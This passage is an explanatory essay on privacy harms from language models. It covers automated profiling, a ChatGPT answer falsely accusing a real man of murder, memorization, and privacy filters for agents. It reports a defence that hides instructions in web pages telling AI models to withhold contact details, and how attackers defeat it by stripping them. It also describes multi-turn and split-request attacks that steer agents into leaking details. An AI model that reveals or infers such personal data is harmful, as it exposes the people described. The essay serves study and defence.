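An attacker who knows a person's name can use a model to collect more information about them. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that starts with a name and an employer or university and searches public sources to build a profile. The paper reports that the profiles are over 90% factually accurate and that each takes under ten minutes and costs less than $3.

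The program also combines facts that reveal little on their own. In one example, a student posts a conference's acceptance email with the name hidden and says it is for their first paper. Another post mentions good food near campus, and the site displays the student's city. If the city has only one university, the conference's public list of papers may reveal the student's name. No single page links the posts to the student, so there is no one page to take down.

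Contact details are even easier to obtain. In *PIIGuard*, Liu, Zha and Chen (2026) created synthetic news pages, each with a reporter's name, phone number, email and postal address, and asked three models for the details. When given the page's code directly, GPT-5.4 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 reproduced all of the details, and DeepSeek's model reproduced 98.5%. When the models had to fetch the pages themselves, GPT-5.4 nano gave out about 95% and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 85%.

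The researchers' defence is an instruction, hidden in the page's code, that tells AI models to leave out contact details. It protected at least 97% of the details when the models received the code directly. When the models fetched the pages themselves, protection depended heavily on where the instruction was placed. An instruction in the footer protected 76.5% of the details from GPT-5.4 nano and all of them from Claude Haiku 4.5, but one in the page's metadata protected hardly any. When an attacker first had another model strip out hidden instructions, protection ranged from 10.5% to 86%, depending on the placement and the wording of the attacker's stripping request.

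The piano teacher could add such an instruction to her own page but not to the seven directories. She might not want to add it at all, since parents looking for lessons may use the same chatbots.

### False claims about real people

A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT whether it had any information about him. It answered that he had murdered two of his children, tried to kill a third and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The story was false, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) reports that it included his real home town and the correct number and sex of his children. The campaign group complained to Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's rule that personal data must be accurate. It asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model.

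Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the true details came from training data or were correct by chance. Removing them from the weights would have made the story less convincing, but it might not have prevented the accusation, because a model can produce a plausible biography for a name that was not in its training data.

OpenAI told Euronews (2025) that the complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that adding web search had since made it more accurate. noyb confirms that ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story but objects that the false information may remain in the system. Although looking people up online makes a chatbot less likely to invent crimes, it creates another privacy risk because the chatbot is more likely to find someone's phone number.

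The Irish Data Protection Commission has taken over the complaint, and noyb still lists it as pending. Before considering accuracy, Jansen asks in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* whether an invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data at all, and concludes that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. The murder story probably qualifies under that test, since it gave the man's full name and presented the crime as fact. If it doesn't, he would have to rely on other law, such as defamation. The case is good evidence that such inventions can be serious, but it doesn't indicate how common they are.

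### Privacy depends on the setting

The student's posts were public, and so was the comment about the hook turn. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers an explanation of why using them was still wrong, which would be hard to explain if privacy only meant secrecy. The theory holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people shared the information. Whether it does depends on who sends the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what kind of information it is and on what terms the sender passed it on. A patient may properly give an insurance agent their policy number but not the notes meant for their doctor.

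Brown, Lee and colleagues applied this idea to language models in *What Does It Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022). They argue that the usual technical protections depend on assumptions that ordinary language doesn't meet. Scrubbing relies on private information having a recognizable form, but people can phrase a secret in countless ways, and words that reveal a secret in one context may be harmless in another. Differential privacy relies on a secret belonging to one record or one person. But if a woman tells a friend about her divorce and the friend asks a sister for advice, the secret is in several people's messages, and a guarantee that covers everything the woman wrote doesn't cover what the others wrote about her.

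A larger unit of privacy would not solve this, because who may properly know a secret varies from one secret to the next. A baker's neighbours may discuss his son's stay in the clinic without breaking any village norm, but a chatbot that reveals it to the son's employer clearly breaks one. No rule about single records can distinguish these cases, since the sentence is the same in both. Brown and colleagues conclude that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use.

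This is a persuasive account of what people care about, but it has two weaknesses as a rule for developers. First, software that has only the text usually can't determine who was meant to read it, whereas a developer can at least check whether it contains a phone number. Second, the rule gives little protection against inference. The Melbourne commuter, for example, meant the comment to be public but didn't foresee what a reader could work out from it.

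### What memorization exposes that the other routes cannot

A model cannot infer the arbitrary digits of an unpublished phone number or the wording of a private letter from a clinic, and live search cannot find them. If the model has trained on the only copy outside a private file, memorization may be the only way for a stranger to get this information. This is the best reason to keep working on preventing memorization, and it applies most strongly to medical notes, private messages and company records. Preventing memorization achieves much less for a phone number on a public page, as long as the page stays up.

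If the piano teacher takes the page down, search tools will lose their source once stored copies expire, but any model that memorized the number will keep it. Deletion doesn't always work for search services either. Chen and colleagues describe AI services that continued to show profiles, including phone numbers, after people had deleted the original posts.

Memorization can also make the other attacks easier. A model that has memorized a page connecting a username to a real name can identify the user without reasoning about their posts. Lermen and colleagues suspect that most training sets include Hacker News and Reddit, and they could not rule out that memorization helped. They point out that their results improved when the models reasoned more, so memorization alone cannot explain the results.

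### Keeping personal data in a separate store

A company whose product needs personal data can leave that data out of training and keep it in a database, which the model queries when it needs a record to answer a question. The database checks the user's permissions before it releases anything. At a clinic, the same model could then show a receptionist the day's appointments and show a doctor the medical notes as well.

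This makes several legal duties much easier to meet. The clinic can correct a patient's address by changing one entry, erase a record by deleting it, answer an access request by looking up the patient's name, and log who read what. It could do none of this if the facts were spread across a model's billions of weights.

The arrangement works only if the company doesn't later train on conversations that contain the records. ChatGPT used conversations for training by default in 2025, according to noyb. A clinic's software that did the same could copy parts of the database into the model's weights.

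The check also has to happen before a record enters the prompt. Models readily repeat text in their prompts, as they did with the synthetic news pages, so telling a model to keep a record confidential is much weaker protection than withholding the record. Even a strict check can establish that the person asking is a doctor, but not whether the doctor is treating the patient or is curious about a neighbour. It also helps only with records that somebody has already identified as personal, which excludes most text from the web.

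### Agents that read private files

An AI agent is a model that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as reading a user's email and negotiating with an insurer. Its weights may contain nothing about the user, because it can get everything it needs from the files it has permission to open. Protecting the user's privacy then means limiting which details from those files it shares, and with whom.

Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NEUROFILTER*, turn this into a rule that software can apply. For each kind of information a and each role ρ, such as doctor or insurance agent, they define

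ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if disclosing a to someone in that role is appropriate, and 0 if it is not

The agent violates privacy when it reveals something for which ψ is 0. This rule is simpler than contextual integrity because it leaves out consent and purpose, but someone still has to set every value of ψ. Attackers may also seek a forbidden detail indirectly, by steering the agent towards it over many messages or by splitting the request into harmless-looking questions whose answers together reveal it.

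NeuroFilter tries to detect such attempts from the model's internal activity. While the model processes a message, one of its layers produces a long list of numbers. The filter computes a weighted sum of these numbers, using weights learned from examples of proper and improper requests, and blocks the message if the sum is too high. For longer conversations, it adds up how far the list moves from one message to the next in the direction associated with improper requests. The filter takes almost no extra computation, but only someone who runs the model can use it.

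To test NeuroFilter, Das and Fioretto generated 80 attacks and 80 harmless conversations with an agent that handles insurance, and used half of them for training. NeuroFilter caught every attack in the other half, usually within three messages, and raised very few false alarms. Llama Guard, a general safety filter from Meta, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged all the harmless conversations. A set of filters built from language models missed only 2.5% of the attacks, but it withheld so much data that the agent could not complete any legitimate task.

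The researchers also found that the pattern for improper requests in the insurance scenario shared almost nothing with the pattern in a scheduling scenario. A filter trained on harmful requests in general never exceeded 65% accuracy on the insurance requests, where guessing would score about 50%. Two synthetic scenarios are a small sample, but the result fits Brown and colleagues' claim that no single rule captures privacy. It also means a company would need to train a filter for each setting, and probably again whenever it fine-tunes the model.

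NeuroFilter checks what outsiders ask, so it does not catch an agent that volunteers a detail. An agent can also reveal something without stating it, for example by ordering a meal that suggests the user's religion or illness. A rule about which facts an agent may disclose doesn't cover these indirect leaks. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for them by giving another model only the agent's outgoing message and asking for up to three guesses about the user's private traits.

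In a statement of 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opposes training on private messages, warns that connecting an agent to health apps creates significant risks, and reports that several companies have committed not to train on especially sensitive data. But the Commission limits the statement to training. The questions of what an agent may read and what it may tell others remain under review.

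Permissions also don't protect people who email someone who uses an agent, because only the owner of the inbox can set them. If the baker's eldest son emails a friend about the clinic, the friend alone decides whether an agent can open the email.
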